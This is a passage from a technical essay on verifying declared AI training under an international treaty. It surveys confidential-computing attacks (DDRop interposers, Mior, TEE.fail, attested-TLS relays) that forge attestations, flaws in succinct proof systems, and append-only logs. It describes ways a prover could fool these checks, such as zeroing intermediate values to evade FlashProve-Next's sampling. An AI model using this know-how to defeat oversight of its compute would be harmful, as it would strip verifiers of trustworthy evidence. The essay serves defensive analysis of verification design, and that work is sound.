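De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited a different gap: the processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. Their interposer, built from $159 of parts, drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On TDX, they used it to give a virtual machine under their control the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The attack does not require a leaked key, because the genuine chip signs the false report. TDX's optional, stronger protection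 mode blocks some of their other results but not this one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that the team planned to release its board designs and code, which other groups could reuse.

Mior is a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, described in *Mior* (2026), the web page of the team that found it. It interferes with start-up so that the firmware's checks pass but critical memory protections never take effect. The team could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious machine produced attestations containing the measurement of a harmless one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a plug-in device such as a graphics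 card. The owner of an AI data centre already meets these conditions.

The Mior team tested only one processor, a Zen 5 model, but suspects that two earlier generations have the same flaw. AMD has listed corrected firmware, dated August 2026, and planned to give server makers a further update in December. A verifier can refuse attestations from older firmware versions. Still, Mior was the third attack in about a year to corrupt the same table of memory permissions during start-up. Tom's Hardware reported that one of the others, Fabricked, could also forge attestation reports. The Mior team says the flaw it found is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix. An analyst who estimates probabilities from past breaks could hardly put this firmware's chance of failure as low as 2%.

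Requiring the latest firmware version may not be enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the seed for the attestation key from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. AMD's chips derive that key from their secrets and the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed could presumably compute the key for a fully patched version and pass as up to date.

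### Which machine answered

Sometimes the verifier needs a live connection to a chip, for example to send it a challenge or to register its key. Attested TLS provides one by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS shows who is at the other end of the connection and attestation shows what software is running, but *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that both checks can pass while referring to different machines.

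Sardar and colleagues used a protocol analysis tool to examine seven ways of tying an attestation to the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on keys, and found that all seven failed. An attacker who obtains a private key generated by software inside the protected machine can relay genuine evidence from one machine while the client is connected to another. The attack requires no physical access. Several vendors have acknowledged the problem, and some have withdrawn the affected code. Sardar writes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an extensive review of Meta's system by the security firm Trail of Bits had missed it. The proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake, when the two ends share a secret that the evidence can include.

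SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) traces the weakness to a design that checks the software's integrity but not the server's location. The relay attack does not directly affect the signed records in the running example, because the verifier does not check them over a live connection. It does affect registration, because a machine elsewhere might answer when the verifier uses an attested connection to learn which keys belong to the declared data centre. The prover faces a similar risk when it sends weights to a TEE in a jointly run facility, since a relay could deliver them to an unprotected computer.

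### Why a GPU's attestation depends on the CPU

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode with its own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this mode extends the protection of a TDX virtual machine. The GPU starts in a protected state, and encryption covers its links to the CPU and to other GPUs. The verifier checks two reports, one from TDX about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA about the GPU.

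The GPU's report is evidence only about the GPU. To conclude that this GPU did the work, the verifier also needs to know that it is attached to the virtual machine in question. The verifier relies on software inside that virtual machine to establish this, and only the CPU's attestation shows that the software is what it should be. If the prover can forge the CPU's report, unprotected software can present a genuine GPU report from somewhere else. Chuang and colleagues did this without needing a flaw in the GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as calling protected virtual machines "the trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system.

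On a rack with chips from both NVIDIA and Intel, a record of GPU training can be trusted only if both companies' security assumptions hold. The damage from DDRop therefore extends to these records, because a TDX machine with a forged launch measurement can also misreport its GPUs.

### The vendors' reply

Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope for its products. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published when the attack became public, Intel wrote that the new research did not change this position. AMD takes the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity*.

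This limit is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Vendors designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, and a stranger with an interposer cannot simply walk into one. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks removing the host from the trust boundary was always a bad aim. In her view, the technology makes it too expensive for anyone to compel a cloud company to disclose customers' data, and the company itself behaves well because one whistleblower could destroy the business. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is sold as protection even from the cloud provider.

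The dispute hardly matters under a treaty, because the operator is the prover. An outside attacker would have to arrange a brief visit to the server in secret, but the prover's technicians have access as part of their normal work. Equipment costing $159 or $1,000 will not deter a state with a national AI programme. Glaze's whistleblower is also a weaker safeguard when the employer is a state, which can treat disclosure as a crime and may regard the deception as a patriotic duty.

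The scope statement also affects how the verifier would learn of a problem. Sardar and colleagues list no entry for either WireTap or TEE.fail in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. They cite the relay flaw's severity score, 7.5 out of 10, as evidence that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. But this comparison omits attacks that were never scored because vendors had ruled them out of scope, and those may be the most serious for a treaty verifier. These attacks are also unlikely to be fixed soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update the memory encryption on existing processors, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for better hardware.

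The reply does not cover Mior, because AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. An attack that begins in the BIOS therefore breaks a protection AMD promised, and AMD is fixing the failure. A treaty verifier can therefore expect vendors to help with faulty firmware, but it needs its own defense against physical access.

### What guards, seals and inspections restore

Google protects its data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to *Physical integrity*. Guards at the prover's data centre would keep out strangers, but they would work for the prover, so the verifier could not rely on them to stop the prover from tampering with the machines. The verifier can assume the machines are physically secure only if someone other than the prover shares control of them, such as the verifier's own staff or a joint inspectorate.

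Such a body would do most of its work when the machines were installed. Inspectors would look for foreign devices, including altered memory modules, which De Meulemeester and colleagues warn an attacker could swap in during transit. They would also need to deal with keys stolen before the inspectors arrived. Intel's processors have a factory reset that gives the machine a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer count. After the reset, the inspectors would seal the machine and add its chip to a list.

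Sakurai's TEE Anchor shows how the list could work. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages, and the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation or the vendor's certificates. The check adds about five milliseconds. It lets the verifier reject reports relayed from another machine, even those forged with that machine's stolen key, because the vendor's certificate ties each key to its chip. The verifier then has to assume only that the listed chips have kept their keys secret, rather than every chip in the world.

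Normally, the organisation that signs also runs the machines. Intel's scheme for platform owners and AMD's scheme for cloud companies likewise depend on the operator's good conduct, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A prover's endorsement of its own chips would add nothing to a treaty, but an inspectorate's signature is useful provided that its seals and guards keep the prover away from the memory.

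Periodic inspection is a poor substitute for seals that hold between visits. An inspector can catch a DDRop-style attack in progress by finding the interposer, but if someone copied a signing key last month and took the equipment away, there is nothing to find and the stolen key can still be used to produce valid signatures. If a seal is broken, the inspectorate should therefore remove the chip from the list, and the verifier should doubt every record the chip has signed since the seal was last found intact. Maintenance complicates this, because replacing a faulty memory module means opening the seal and installing a new part.

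Inspecting hardware in person is slow. Proof of Cloud, a project run by several blockchain companies, sends human witnesses to confirm that a given provider controls specific hardware, and *Physical integrity* concludes that checking each processor this way does not scale. If inspecting one server took 15 minutes, a data centre with 5,000 of them would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks for one person.

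Custody requires the parties to trust more people and objects. The verifier has to assume that nobody can open and reclose a seal without leaving a trace, that the inspectors would recognise a doctored module, and that enough of the guards are honest. The prover has to worry about the inspectors. DDRop also reports switching another user's virtual machine into a debugging mode and copying its memory, although this worked only in TDX's default mode. An inspector who left a $159 board behind, and had help from someone who controlled the server's software, might be able to copy the prover's model weights in the same way. Each side would therefore want to watch the other's staff at the racks.

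Guards cannot stop Mior, because the prover needs to run its own BIOS and hypervisor to operate the data centre. The verifier depends on patched firmware to prevent this kind of attack, and perhaps also on having some influence over which BIOS the machines use.

### Rows for the tally

These are the entries for the hardware layer, assuming the designers keep it instead of choosing a stack without mutually trusted chips.

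| Row | Assumption | Protects | Evidence as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The vendor keeps chip secrets and certificate keys safe and shares them with nobody | Both | A government might compel a vendor in its own country |
| T2 | The firmware sets up the protections and measures software correctly | Both | Mior and Fabricked broke this on AMD chips; AMD has listed a fix for Mior |
| T3 | The expected measurement belongs to the program both sides reviewed, and that program records honestly | Both | Requires builds that both sides can reproduce |
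| T4 | The GPU's own key and firmware are sound, and it is attached to the virtual machine that reports it | Both | TEE.fail broke the attachment through the CPU |
| T5 | The evidence comes from a listed chip in the declared data centre | Soundness | Relays defeated seven designs for live connections; matching chip identifiers helps |
| T6 | No listed chip has leaked its signing key | Soundness | WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel chips; another attack extracted the seed on AMD's Milan |
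| T7 | A chip that has leaked its key leaves the list before the verifier relies on it | Soundness | Depends on somebody noticing the leak |
| T8 | Memory protection withstands physical access | Both | TEE.fail and DDRop broke this on Intel and AMD server chips |
| T9 | Seals, guards and inspectors prevent physical access | Both | Commercial clouds rely on guards, but the guards work for the operator |
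| T10 | The random numbers that hide logged data are unpredictable | Secrecy | Some AMD processors returned weak ones |
| T11 | Inspectors attach no devices of their own | Secrecy | Depends on the prover's supervision |

For soundness the rows combine as follows:

sound if T1 and T2 and T3 and T4 and T5 and (T6 or T7) and (T8 or T9)

T6 and T7 are likely to fail together, because nobody has a reason to revoke a key that a prover has secretly stolen, even though in theory each assumption backs up the other. T8 is already false for the Intel and AMD server processors that researchers have attacked. With those processors, T9 is a single point of failure.

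## Succinct arguments

A stolen signing key does not help the prover forge the succinct arguments for the 300 selected segments. Their reliability depends on P in the formula for the small case. P combines several assumptions, some about mathematics and some about software.

### From a program to a short proof

The prover first translates the program into equations over a finite field, meaning whole numbers whose arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving claims about language models, converts every table of a neural network's weights or intermediate values into a table of integers. Matrix products and additions translate directly into equations, but exponentials and similar functions do not, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Further equations force the output of one layer to be the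 input of the next.

Suppose the result includes n multiplication equations, a₁ × b₁ = c₁, a₂ × b₂ = c₂ and so on, where n is about a million. The prover finds the polynomial A that equals a₁ at 1, a₂ at 2 and so on, and does the same for B and C. All the equations hold exactly when A(X)B(X) − C(X) is zero at every whole number from 1 to n. That happens exactly when it is a multiple of Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − n), so the prover has to supply a further polynomial H with

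A(X)B(X) − C(X) = Z(X)H(X)

If even one equation is false, no H can make the two sides equal. They are then different polynomials of degree below 2n, so they agree at fewer than 2n points. The verifier compares the two sides at a single random point r. If the field has about 2^128 elements and n is 2^20, a false claim passes this check with probability at most 2^21/2^128, or 2^-107.

The prover must commit to the polynomials before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose polynomials that match only at r. After receiving r, it reveals the polynomials' values at r, with evidence that these come from the committed polynomials. Most systems use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which generates r by hashing the commitments. The proof consists of the commitments, a few values and the evidence. To make it zero-knowledge, the prover adds random terms to the polynomials so that the values at r reveal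 nothing about the data.

Two main families of proof system differ in how the prover commits.

### Elliptic curves and the setup ceremony

Pairing-based proofs use elliptic curves, whose points can be added by a rule. Multiplying a point G by a number s is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from G and sG on an ordinary computer.

In the most common scheme, KZG, a setup procedure generates a secret number s and publishes the curve points G, sG, s²G and so on. Anyone can combine these into the single point P(s)G, which is the commitment to a polynomial P, without learning s. Since P(r) = v exactly when X − r divides P(X) − v, the prover shows that P(r) = v by committing to the quotient. The verifier then checks the division at s using a pairing, an operation on curve points that can test whether one hidden number is the product of two others. The complete proof is often smaller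 than a kilobyte.

Anyone who learns s can forge a proof that P(r) equals any false value v, by dividing the number P(s) − v by s − r and committing to the result. A setup ceremony is meant to prevent this. Each participant in turn multiplies its own secret number into the published points and then destroys that number. The final s is the product of all the secret numbers, so nobody can reconstruct it without every one of them. The ceremony therefore relies on the threshold assumption that at least one participant is honest.

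A treaty verifier can improve on this by taking part in the ceremony. If its staff destroy their number, it is protected even if all the other participants collude. The verifier still has to assume that its staff were loyal and that their computer leaked nothing, and the prover's intelligence service would have a strong reason to interfere with both. The prover risks less, because in the standard systems somebody who knows s can forge proofs but cannot extract the secret data from honest ones, provided the published points are well formed, which anyone can check.

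Groth16, a system known for very small proofs, needs a separate ceremony for each fixed set of equations, so any change to the training program would require a new one. PLONK and similar systems can use a single ceremony for every program up to a maximum size. Some curve-based systems, such as Halo 2, need no ceremony. The digital currency Zcash uses Halo 2 for its newest privacy pool, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

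Pairing-based proofs also depend on certain elliptic-curve problems staying hard, and a large quantum computer could solve these with Shor's algorithm. The security proofs usually idealise the curve as well, by assuming that an attacker can only combine points in the permitted ways.

### Hashes and spot checks

Hash-based proofs need no secret setup. The prover evaluates each polynomial at many more points than are needed to determine it, hashes the values into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Such a list of values is a codeword of a Reed-Solomon code. If the polynomial has degree below k and the list has n entries, the code's rate is ρ = k/n. At rate 1/2, the list is twice as long as it needs to be, and any two different valid lists differ in more than half of their entries.

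The root fixes the list of values but does not show that they lie on a low-degree polynomial. If a cheating prover commits to values that do not, the reasoning that low-degree polynomials agree at few points no longer applies. The verifier therefore needs a proximity test. In the widely used FRI protocol, the prover splits the list in two, combines the halves using a random number, and repeats this until the list is short enough to read in full. The verifier then checks at random positions that the prover combined the halves correctly.

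Spot checks can only reject lists that are far from valid, meaning that they differ from every codeword in more than a share δ of their entries. They cannot distinguish a list with three wrong entries in a million from a valid one. Each check catches a far-from-valid list with probability roughly δ, so t checks all miss it with probability roughly (1 − δ)^t. A larger δ means fewer checks and a smaller proof. The table shows the effect at rate 1/2, counting only errors from the spot checks.

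| Largest δ the designer relies on | Value at rate 1/2 | Checks needed for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding radius, (1 − ρ)/2 | 25% | 309 |
| Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ | 29.3% | 256 |
| Capacity, 1 − ρ | 50% | 128 |

A damaged list has at most one codeword within the unique decoding radius. It may have several within the Johnson radius, but the number stays small. Beyond capacity, the number of nearby codewords can be exponentially large, and a cheating prover could choose afterwards which one to claim it meant.

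Another risk of mixing is that two lists that are far from valid could, for an unlucky random number z, mix into a list that is close to valid. A proximity gap guarantees that few values of z are unlucky. If about n values are unlucky in a field of size q, the error is about n/q, which is 2^-108 for a list of 2^20 entries and a field of size 2^128.

Hash-based systems need the hash to resist collisions. Their short proofs, like most pairing-based proofs, also rely on the random oracle model because they use Fiat-Shamir, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hash outputs. Two states could avoid this assumption if the verifier sent random challenges while the prover was generating the proof. The record would then convince only the verifier, since a third country could suspect the two states of having arranged the challenges together.

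### What became of the proximity-gap conjecture

Researchers had proved proximity gaps up to the Johnson radius, but many projects set their parameters using the conjecture that the gaps hold almost up to capacity. Each check provides exactly twice as many bits of security at capacity as at the Johnson radius, whatever the code's rate, so the conjecture let designers halve the number of checks.

In November 2025, six papers on the subject appeared within a week, according to *Proximity Gaps*, an explainer by the proof-system auditing firm zkSecurity. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures in the strong form that reaches up to capacity, and proposed weaker replacements. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, proved that up to the Johnson radius the number of unlucky values grows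 only in proportion to n, where the earlier bound grew with n². But they also showed that for any fixed power of n, some code has more unlucky values than that at a distance well short of the limit. If n is 2^20, for example, n⁵ is 2^100. If that many of 2^128 values were unlucky, a cheating prover would succeed about once in 270 million attempts, and it can make that many if it generates proofs in private.

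zkSecurity estimated the cost of responding. Moving back to parameters with a full proof would double the size of the proofs and roughly double the verifier's work, while adopting the weaker conjecture would add only 2–3%. Either way, the prover's own workload would hardly change.

Researchers made progress in the other direction the next year, much of it in response to the Proximity Prize, an Ethereum Foundation competition. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the competition's main challenges. In September 2026, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* how to find all the codewords near a damaged list, at any fixed margin below capacity, for codes over prime fields. Jeronimo quickly extended the method to proximity gaps in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity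 and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2026), and called his exchanges with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro crucial to the main results. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi later simplified both proofs in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026).

Jeronimo proves that, at a fixed margin below capacity, there are at most n^C unlucky values for long enough lists, where C depends on the margin. This is compatible with the disproofs of 2025, because C can grow without limit as the margin shrinks. The theorem does not yet help anyone choose parameters, because Jeronimo gives no competitive value for C and no useful guarantee for lists of a given small length. If C were 10, a list of 2^20 entries would need a field of more than 2^328 elements to bring this error below 2^-128, and arithmetic in a field that large would be slow.

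Other results from 2026 limit the guarantees designers can expect. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) refuted a conjecture that, over prime fields, the number of codewords near a damaged list stays constant as the list's length n increases. That number can grow in proportion to n, even at a fixed margin below capacity. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, report that researchers have ruled out a general guarantee like Jeronimo's beyond the Johnson radius for some codes over binary fields, which several new proof systems use.

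Results with usable error bounds stay near the Johnson radius. Jo (2026), in *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius*, identified one specific prime field, of size below 2^256, in which the mixing error stays below 2^-128 one step past the radius. Chiesa and colleagues stay within the radius and change the mixing rule. They multiply one list's entry at each point x by α + βx, where α and β are random, while the usual rule multiplies the whole list by a single random number. For a list of 2^20 entries and a field of size 2^128, their bound on the error is about 2^-122, compared with 2^-108 for the usual rule.

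A treaty can use the safest option because its verifier can handle larger proofs. Kadianakis explains that Ethereum needs small proofs because they have to travel across its network reliably and on time. A treaty verifier would receive its proofs once, over an ordinary connection. If each of the 600 proofs in the running example were 600 kibibytes, the first size limit that the Ethereum Foundation set, they would total less than 400 megabytes. Halving that total would not justify relying on an unproved conjecture.

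### Counting the bits that are proved

A verifier still has to know how much security a particular system has. The Ethereum Foundation built a tool called soundcalc for this purpose. It takes the parameters of a zkVM, a proof system that can prove the run of any ordinary program, and estimates its security from the latest proved bounds and known attacks. In December 2025 Kadianakis announced three milestones:

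- By the end of February 2026, teams should connect their proof systems to soundcalc.
- By the end of May, they should reach 100 bits of provable security, with final proofs of at most 600 kibibytes.
- By the end of 2026, they should reach 128 bits, with final proofs of at most 300 kibibytes.

In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) moved the last deadline forward to early December. It has only just arrived, and any given system may not have met it. They also extended soundcalc to cover table lookups, the technique zkLLMPoT uses for exponentials. A treaty verifier should run the calculation on the exact parameters it plans to accept and confirm that its verification software enforces them.

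Soundcalc is only as reliable as the theorems behind it, whose proofs have become long and difficult. Harsha and colleagues, specialists in the field, say they needed several extended conversations with Claude to understand the two proofs they simplified. Computer-checked proofs reduce reliance on human referees. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation and its partners launched better.codes, an open challenge in which participants use their own AI agents to try to prove a higher security level for a single Reed-Solomon problem, koalaIRS12. The target is 128 bits. Software confirms that each submission proves exactly the required statement, and Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, verifies the proof. The launch announcement gives no starting level, but a public leaderboard shows the best bound so far.

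Even 128 bits for koalaIRS12 would cover only one component. According to Chiesa and colleagues, a full system's security also depends on the errors from repeated mixing and from the spot checks, and on the security of the commitments and of Fiat-Shamir. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) comes closer to covering a whole system. It gives a computer-checked bound on the chance that a cheating prover gets a hash-based proof system to accept a false statement. One of its results about mixing applies only when fewer than a third of n − k entries are wrong. At rate 1/2, that limit is about 17% of the list, well inside the unique decoding radius.

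### Equations that permit too much

A succinct argument shows that a program's equations are satisfied, but the equations may not describe the program correctly. Suppose a program divides 17 by 5, and a programmer translates this as 17 = 5q + r, where q and r are whole numbers. Honest software fills in q = 3 and r = 2, but q = 2 and r = 7 also satisfy the equation, because the programmer forgot to require that r be less than 5. Every test with honest software passes, yet a dishonest prover can prove the wrong quotient even when the proof system provides its full 128 bits of security.

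Zcash's Orchard pool had a flaw of this type for four years. The pool hides payment details and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that nobody is creating money. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that one part of the equations was too loose, so a prover could put false inputs into an elliptic curve multiplication and still pass the check. Hornby found the flaw on May 29, 2026, while reviewing the equations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before. On a local test network, his exploit created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins. Developers fixed the live network within days.

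Because the proofs are private, no one can tell from cryptography alone whether anyone used the flaw before then. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone did, partly because leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and few people could have found it. However, a state could hire such people and give them the same AI models.

A treaty verifier would at least have a better remedy if someone found a mistake in the equations after it had accepted a claim. The logged hashes would still be in place, so the prover could prove the same 300 segments again with corrected equations. An agreement would have to require the prover to keep the data.

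After the discovery, zkSecurity (2026) spent a week auditing the Zcash code and produced a Lean proof that the main Orchard equations match the currency's specification. This is much stronger evidence than testing, but the auditors translated the equations into Lean by hand with the help of AI, and nothing checks mechanically that the translation matches the code that Zcash runs. In one place, the AI-written translation excluded empty messages, the only case in which a real flaw appears. The flaw did no harm in Orchard, which never uses empty messages, but another program that used the same component could have been vulnerable while the Lean proof still passed.

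The audit is also relevant to the running example, where each proof has to recompute a logged hash. If the log used SHA-256, the proof's equations would have to include that function. The Halo 2 code library has equations for SHA-256, but zkSecurity notes that they are known to have serious soundness problems. The client left them out of the audit because Orchard doesn't use them. A team that trusted the library's reputation and used these equations in a verification project would have a broken proof system.

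With a zkVM, experts can review a single set of equations for a simple processor, and anyone can then compile an ordinary program to run on it. This avoids writing new equations for each program, but it adds the assumption that the compiler preserves each program's meaning. The verifier also has to assume that its own verification software performs every check, because even perfect equations would not help if the software skipped one.

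Mistakes can also hurt an honest prover. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*, about a tool that looks for faults in zkVMs, describes a valid computation that crashes the proving software. On a blockchain, such a crash could stop the network from finalising transactions. Under a treaty, it would leave a compliant state unable to prove its compliance.

### Proving a copy of the model

AI training is also hard to prove because chips calculate with floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. Reproducing this rounding in equations takes a lot of computation, so most systems prove an integer version of the calculation instead. With a scale of 1,000, for instance, a weight of 0.12345 becomes the integer 123. Liang and colleagues take this approach, but their system proves a finished model's test score, not its training. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses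 test texts, and the trainer proves how well an integer copy of the model scores on them. Proving the operations that Liang and colleagues measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion.

They avoided proving the training process because of the computation required. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is small by current standards.

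An integer substitute would not work for the claim in the running example. Each proof must show that running the declared code produces the final state whose hash is in the log. The substitute would end in a slightly different state with a different hash, so an honest prover would fail. The designers could train with arithmetic that the equations reproduce exactly, which might slow training. Or the proof could show that the logged state is within some tolerance of the correct one, but the verifier would then have to assume that nobody can hide anything important within that tolerance.

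*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies a tolerance to inference, the running of a finished model. The system is for customers who want to check whether a company answered with the model it advertised. The company commits once to its real weights and number formats, and its model runs as usual in floating point. Afterwards, the company proves a random sample of the computation in small blocks. For each sampled block, the proof recomputes the result from the inputs the chip actually used and checks that the chip's output is within a permitted rounding error. Because every block starts again from the chip's own values, rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. In about 3.8 million checks on five models, no honest result fell outside the limits.

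An accepted proof means that the provider holds a record of a computation that matches the committed model and produced the response, within two public thresholds. The first limits the share of the computation, measured by computing work, that can fall outside the rounding limits. The second limits the share of words or word fragments in the response that can break the rule for choosing them. Both thresholds are 50% by default, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the response, every time and still pass.

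The number of samples needed depends on the threshold fraction of bad blocks. If half the blocks are bad, 105 random samples all miss them with probability 2^-105. Song allows for a provider that makes 2^64 attempts in private, which raises the chance that one succeeds to 2^-41. The system samples three separate pools, so it needs 315 samples in total. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total to 2,073 samples and takes about 6.6 times as much work.

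In one test, a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds to generate on a GPU. The proof was 8 megabytes, and a CPU can check it in about 10 milliseconds. The test drew its samples using an outside random seed, which allows fewer of them. Song has not finished showing that this faster version reveals nothing about the secret data, and a state could not use it for its most valuable model until that is done.

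Song chose the thresholds to catch commercial cheating. A company that secretly switches to a cheaper model makes nearly every block bad, so a 50% threshold catches it. The system explicitly does not cover some cheats designed to evade its checks. In one, the provider sets the model's intermediate values to zero for the earlier part of a text, so that later calculations on them are trivially consistent. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could skip 92% of the computation for that part of the text, while the measured share of bad computation stayed near 4%. Song calls such cheats exotic, but a state trying to hide a weapons-related model would look for this kind of gap.

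Using the method under a treaty would require extending it from inference to training and choosing much stricter thresholds. With a 50% threshold, a prover could use nearly half the computation in every segment for undeclared data. As with other succinct arguments, the verifier would still need the hardware layer to connect the record to the data centre.

### Rows for the tally

Some of these rows apply only to pairing-based proofs and others only to hash-based proofs. The designers would choose one family of proof systems, so not every row would apply to their stack. H is the assumption from the small case, and other layers also depend on it.

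| Row | Assumption | Protects | Evidence as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Soundness | No practical attack on SHA-256 |
| P1 | The hash used for Fiat-Shamir behaves like a random oracle | Soundness | Fails for contrived programs; live challenges avoid it |
| P2 | The elliptic curve problems are hard (pairing-based) | Soundness | A large quantum computer would solve them |
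| P3 | At least one ceremony participant destroyed its secret number (pairing-based) | Soundness | The verifier can take part itself |
| P4 | The proximity test is as strong as the parameters assume (hash-based) | Soundness | Proved up to the Johnson radius; the strong conjectures are false |
| P5 | The equations allow only correct runs of the reviewed program | Soundness | The Zcash flaw lasted four years |
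| P6 | The compiler and the verification software are correct | Soundness | Computer-checked proofs do not always cover the code in use |
| P7 | Nobody can hide a forbidden computation within the rounding tolerance | Soundness | FlashProve-Next leaves out some cheats designed around its checks |
| P8 | The proof and the proving software reveal no secret data | Secrecy | The argument for FlashProve-Next's faster version is unfinished |

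For soundness the two families give different formulas:

pairing-based: sound if H and P1 and P2 and P3 and P5 and P6 and P7

hash-based: sound if H and P1 and P4 and P5 and P6 and P7

With parameters inside the Johnson radius, P4 rests on published proofs and is probably the safest of the P rows. P5, P6 and P7 are more likely to fail, and they appear in both formulas, so switching families would not remove them.

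## Append-only logs

Each succinct argument in the running example is about a hash in the log, so the proofs are of little use if the prover can replace hashes after the beacon publishes. The log has to prevent this, and hashing alone is not enough.

### A tree over eight entries

Suppose a log holds eight entries with hashes h1 to h8. In its Merkle tree, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2, and so on up to the root.

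```
                  root
             /            \
        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
    h12      h34       h56      h78
   /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
  h1  h2   h3  h4    h5  h6   h7  h8
```

To show that entry 3 is in the tree, the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log.

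A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. When this log held six entries, its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. A reader who kept that root receives h1234, h56 and h78. Hashing h1234 with h56 reproduces the old root. Hashing h56 with h78 gives h5678, and hashing h1234 with h5678 gives the new root. Both roots therefore commit to the same first six entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets out exact rules for building the hash tree in Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity. In a tree of 10,000 segments built by those rules, inclusion proofs for the first 8,192 entries need 14 hashes each, and the rest need 12 or 8. The proofs for all 300 selected segments would fit in 135 kilobytes. A consistency proof would need at most 15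 hashes.

The rules also require one byte before an entry and a different byte before a pair of hashes. Without this, someone could present the pair h1 and h2 as an entry, and the root would still match.

### What the hash function guarantees

Collision resistance prevents silent edits to an append-only log. An accident in 2021 demonstrated this, when one bit flipped in a stored hash in a Certificate Transparency log with more than 65 million entries. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explained that repairing the log would require finding an input that produced the damaged hash, which is infeasible. The operator could not quietly fix even an innocent error, and Google's Chrome browser retired the log.

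Hashing leaves other gaps, and the verifier needs a separate assumption to fill each one.

| What can still go wrong | What fills the gap |
|---|---|
| The operator shows two readers different logs | A threshold of honest log witnesses |
| A suspicious entry sits in the log unnoticed | Someone who reads the log |
| The data behind a hash disappears | Retained data |
| A record never reaches the log, or is false when it arrives | A trustworthy recorder at the point of entry |

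### How many witnesses an operator must corrupt

A log operator can keep two internally consistent trees and show each to different readers, which is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues say that clients must therefore treat every log as "a trusted third party" until some other mechanism addresses this problem.

A witness for an append-only log stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two, so an honest witness never signs conflicting histories. Witnesses do not check the content of the entries. Transparency.dev, a website about such logs, gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate.

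Suppose the verifier requires signatures from 3 of 5 witnesses, A to E, and the operator has corrupted only E. The operator shows one tree to A and B and another to C and D. E signs both, so each tree has three signatures. The operator therefore needs its own signing key and one corrupt witness to get both trees accepted.

On the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, a participant proposed requiring 8 of 15 witness devices. Niels Möller thought this was a reasonable start, but said the easiest way to attack the devices might be through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one.

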